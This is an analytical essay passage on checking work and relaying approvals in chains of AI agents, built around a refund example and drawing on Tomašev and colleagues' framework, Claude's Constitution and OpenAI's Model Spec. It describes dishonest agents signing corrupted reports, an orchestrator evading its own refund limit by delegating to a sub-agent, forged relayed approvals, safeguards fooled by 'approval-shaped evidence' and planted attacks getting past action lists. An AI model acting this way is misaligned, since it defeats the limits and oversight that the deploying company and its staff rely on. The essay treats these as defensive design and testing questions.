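B's digital signature proves that B signed the report and that nobody has altered it since, so B can't easily deny later having sent it. But the signature doesn't prove that C checked 200 parcels, that a score of 0.87 means anything, or that B reported everything, including any crate of parcels that C never opened. Tomašev and colleagues want every participant to sign all messages, but they also list subtly corrupted progress reports among the threats to their system, and a dishonest agent can sign those too.

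Even an honest report can mislead. Suppose C's records are wrong for 10 of the 200 parcels. If B compares 20 randomly chosen records with the photographs, it has a 34% chance of picking none of the wrong ones. If it compares 100, the chance is below 0.1%. B could truthfully sign "no errors found" after either check if it picked none of the wrong records, and A can't tell how strong that evidence is without knowing how B checked.

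### Checking the agent that checks

A therefore has to judge how well B monitors C. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring. The certifier could, for instance, plant wrong records among C's and count how many B catches. Certification suits work that B does the same way each time, because the certificate is evidence about B's procedure and not about today's parcels. If B cut its sample from 100 to 20 last week, an old certificate would give A false confidence.

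A can also ask for evidence about the result itself, and the framework offers four ways to get it:

| Method | How it works | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Direct inspection | The client examines the result | Results with a clear right answer, such as code that has to pass tests |
| Outside audit | A specialist agent, a human expert or a panel examines it | Work that the client lacks the expertise or permission to examine |
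| Cryptographic proof | The worker proves that it ran a particular program correctly on particular data, without revealing the data | Exactly defined calculations on confidential data |
| Consensus | Several agents judge the result, and those in the majority earn a reward | Complex work that language models have to judge |

An outside inspector could open a few of the parcels. A cryptographic proof could show, without revealing any addresses, that C's program matched photographs to orders correctly, but it could not show that the photographs were of the right parcels. Consensus among judges would add little if they all ran on the same model, a danger Tomašev and colleagues also mention.

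In the framework, B delivers its finished work along with the chain of attestations from the agents below it. C also signs an attestation at this point, which A is supposed to use to confirm that B verified C's work properly. That seems too optimistic, because C's signature shows what C claimed about the parcels and could look the same if B had forwarded the claim unread. A would learn more from a list of the records B examined, with the result for each.

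The framework also gives B a financial reason to check. B is liable to A for C's failures and can try to recover the loss from C. B (or, realistically, its owner) may also have to deposit money before starting, which addresses Kolt's worry that an AI orchestrator has no money to lose. The work then counts as successful unless A challenges it within a set period and matches the deposit. But this also gives B a reason to keep quiet about C's mistakes until the period ends, after which B risks only its reputation.

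Tomašev and colleagues propose that if a result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegating agent should split the task until each part fits an available check. This works for many technical tasks, but the separate checks can miss the purpose of the original task. For example, an instruction to treat customers fairly might be split into checking the purchase date, checking the photograph and calculating the amount. Each step is easy to verify, but a customer could go through all three and still get an unfair decision.

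Careful verification also adds delay and expense, which Tomašev and colleagues call a reliability premium. They would allow cheap checks for routine tasks and require thorough ones for critical tasks. Agents that compete on price have a reason to skip checks, so their framework requires minimum checks for work such as financial transactions.

### Orders that agents carry out without question

A report can be accurate and still describe the wrong work if the instruction changed as it was passed down. Tomašev and colleagues use "zone of indifference", a term from research on organisations, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. They argue that safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone for current AI models, and that a model complies with any request that doesn't clearly break a rule.

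In a long chain, small misunderstandings can pass from agent to agent without anyone objecting. For example, the head of support might ask her orchestrator to clear the refund backlog by tonight. The orchestrator tells its sub-agents to close every request by six o'clock, and one that is running late rejects its last forty requests unread. No safety filter would block an instruction to close requests. The forty customers lose their refunds because no agent asked whether "close" included rejecting requests unread.

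Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a request is technically safe but too ambiguous in its context, and then to challenge the sender or ask a human to verify it. They call this "dynamic cognitive friction". Challenging a request may go against a model's training, because models tend to please whoever instructs them, and a sub-agent may be as reluctant to contradict its orchestrator as a junior doctor is to contradict a senior one.

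An agent also has to realise that it doesn't understand, and Tomašev and colleagues note that AI models are prone to overconfidence even when they are wrong. Friction helps with orders that look doubtful to the agent, but wrong orders often look fine. For example, a sub-agent told that customers have ninety days to return goods, when the limit is thirty, has a clear instruction and no reason to question it.

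### What the questions cost

Every question takes somebody's time. Suppose the company's policy doesn't settle 10 of the 10,000 refund requests. The sub-agents ask about 9 of these, but they also ask unnecessary questions about 5% of the rest. The head of support then gets about 509 questions. At two minutes each, they would take her 17 hours, and only one in 57 would be necessary. If the sub-agents asked unnecessary questions about only 0.5% of the rest, she would get about 59 questions, which would take her two hours, and about one in seven would be necessary.

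The first version would probably produce the same hurried clicking as Claude Code's permission prompts did. Tomašev and colleagues call this danger alarm fatigue. They would let agents proceed without interruption when either the stakes or the uncertainty is low, and require a justification or human action otherwise. That is sensible, but the agent, or the software around it, would have to estimate the stakes and the uncertainty.

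The timing of an agent's question also matters. If all twenty sub-agents are unsure what "close" means, one question before they start can settle the meaning for ten thousand requests. Such a question, like the plans Claude Code shows its users, concerns a decision the person understands.

For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose fixed stopping points, which they call liability firebreaks. At each one, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or halt and request fresh authority from the human principal. Accepting liability requires no human attention, but someone with the money to cover the agent's liabilities must stand behind it, while requesting authority only works if a person is available to answer.

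Anthropic faces the same trade-off. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude, tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It also says that checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks makes Claude annoying and less useful.

### When an approval arrives through another agent

Many questions will reach the orchestrator before they reach a person, and the orchestrator may answer them itself. It may also pass on an approval that it had no authority to give.

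The constitution defines Claude's principals as Anthropic, the operator (a company or individual that builds something with Claude) and the user. When one Claude agent directs others, it counts as their operator, user or both. It should treat any commands in their answers as information, not as instructions to follow. Claude also doesn't have to obey agents that aren't its principals, such as one negotiating for the other side.

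The direction of a message therefore matters. If sub-agent seven tells the orchestrator that the head of support has approved a €400 refund, the message is evidence that an approval may exist, and the orchestrator can look for it. If the orchestrator sends the same message to sub-agent seven, it comes from a principal, so the sub-agent would normally follow it.

But suppose the company has told all its agents that only the head of support can approve a refund above €50. The nearest rule in the constitution covers cases where a user's message includes text supposedly written by the operator or Anthropic. Claude should be wary of trusting that text more than it trusts the user, unless something verifies it. By the same reasoning, sub-agent seven should trust the orchestrator's message about the €400 refund only as far as it trusts the orchestrator, which can't approve a refund that large. The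 sub-agent should therefore hold the refund until it finds the approval in the company's records or hears from the head of support.

This depends on the sub-agent knowing that the €50 limit came from someone above the orchestrator. If the orchestrator wrote all of the sub-agent's instructions, it could have left out the limit or presented it as its own, and the sub-agent would then have no reason to hesitate.

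Claude can be less suspicious of unverified messages that ask for more caution. If the orchestrator claims that the head of support wants all refunds above €30 put on hold, the sub-agent can comply, because it would accept that request from the orchestrator anyway. This makes sense because a wrongly delayed refund is usually easier to correct than a wrongly paid one. However, anyone who can send a message could slow the whole system down by inventing cautious orders.

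*Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* criticises the constitution for not really considering communication between agents and between models. This is slightly unfair, because the constitution does have rules on orchestrators and sub-agents, though they take up only a few paragraphs. Anthropic expects to add more detailed guidance for systems with several models.

Anthropic's products may already be more explicit. According to *Where the check lives* (2026), a blog post that draws on someone else's analysis of the software, each new session in a test version of Claude Code's Projects feature receives the instruction "A peer session cannot grant escalation." The feature also labels a coordinator's notes as coming from another Claude session, not the user. These labels give a sub-agent some of the information it needs to judge a relayed approval. No software enforces the labels,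 so the model has to read them and act accordingly, although a permission prompt or the automatic classifier can still block a command.

### The same refund under OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

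The Spec resolves conflicting instructions through a chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March, says that every instruction gets an authority level, which determines what the model should follow. According to the summary of the October version in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within those, and users direct the model's work within both. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found that the order is essentially unchanged, but the new text adds a note that the model should not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly.

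Suppose the refund agents run on OpenAI's models. The company deploying them is the developer and has set the €50 limit, the head of support is the user, and the orchestrator is neither. On the most natural reading, the orchestrator's messages carry only the authority that the company or the head of support has given it, so its report that she approved €400 doesn't lift the limit. Her own approval would lift it, because the company's rule allows that.

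The new note adds a duty for the orchestrator. Say its login allows refunds only up to €50, but sub-agent seven has an older login with no limit. The orchestrator must not get around its own limit by sending the €400 refund to sub-agent seven. This usefully supplements rules about whom to obey, because the orchestrator has information about its own restrictions that the sub-agent may lack.

Under the chain of command, the agent that posted "GO" in the July attack could not authorise anything, because it was not OpenAI, a developer or a user. Mowshowitz also quotes a rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task seems to be part of an evaluation. Agents that follow this rule could not excuse an attack on another company's servers as part of a test. However, OpenAI has also moved the principle of controlling side effects down to a level that users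 can override. An agent could therefore receive a relayed message saying that the user has waived the principle, and would have to decide whether to believe the message.

### Whether models follow such rules

The developers don't promise that their models follow their published guidelines. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its ideals. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

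*SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own published rules. An AI system wrote prompts to bring out the relevant behaviour, and other models judged the answers. The researchers found gaps in consistency of up to 20%. In one example, a model made unrealistic guarantees when it was supposed to be rationally optimistic. This shows that publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it, but the models are now old and the result covers behaviour in general.

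A researcher could test relayed approvals directly by giving a sub-agent a limit, having its orchestrator falsely claim that a person had lifted it, and counting how often the sub-agent exceeded the limit without checking the claim. The test would also need genuine approvals, because a sub-agent that refused every approval would get a perfect score on the forged ones.

For now, the best evidence comes from real failures such as the July attack, though most of those agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the models that OpenAI sells may behave better. Claude Code's classifier has also detected consent where there was none. In a passage that Kelly quotes in *AI Agent Permissions*, Anthropic describes the classifier as accepting "approval-shaped evidence" as sufficient. An orchestrator's message that "the head of support approved this" is evidence of that kind.

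Issuing permissions from software outside the model can make safety depend less on whether the model obeys its rules. *Where the check lives* describes CapScope, a test system from Peking University, in which 46 of 75 planted attacks got past a conventional list of forbidden actions. Only 3 succeeded when software outside the model's context issued the permissions, but the average run then took 316 seconds instead of 145.

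The company could protect approvals with the same kind of credential it uses for permissions. The head of support would sign an approval for €400 on request 7,312, which the orchestrator could pass to the payment software but not alter. A signature is more useful here than on B's report about the parcels, because the payment software only has to check that the head of support approved this refund, whereas A needed to find out whether B's statement was true.

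Her decision can still be wrong if the information she had was wrong. She may have signed because B's report on the returned parcels listed no errors. If request 7,312 belongs to one of the ten parcels that C recorded wrongly, the company will pay €400 for a coat that never came back, even though both the report and the approval have valid signatures.
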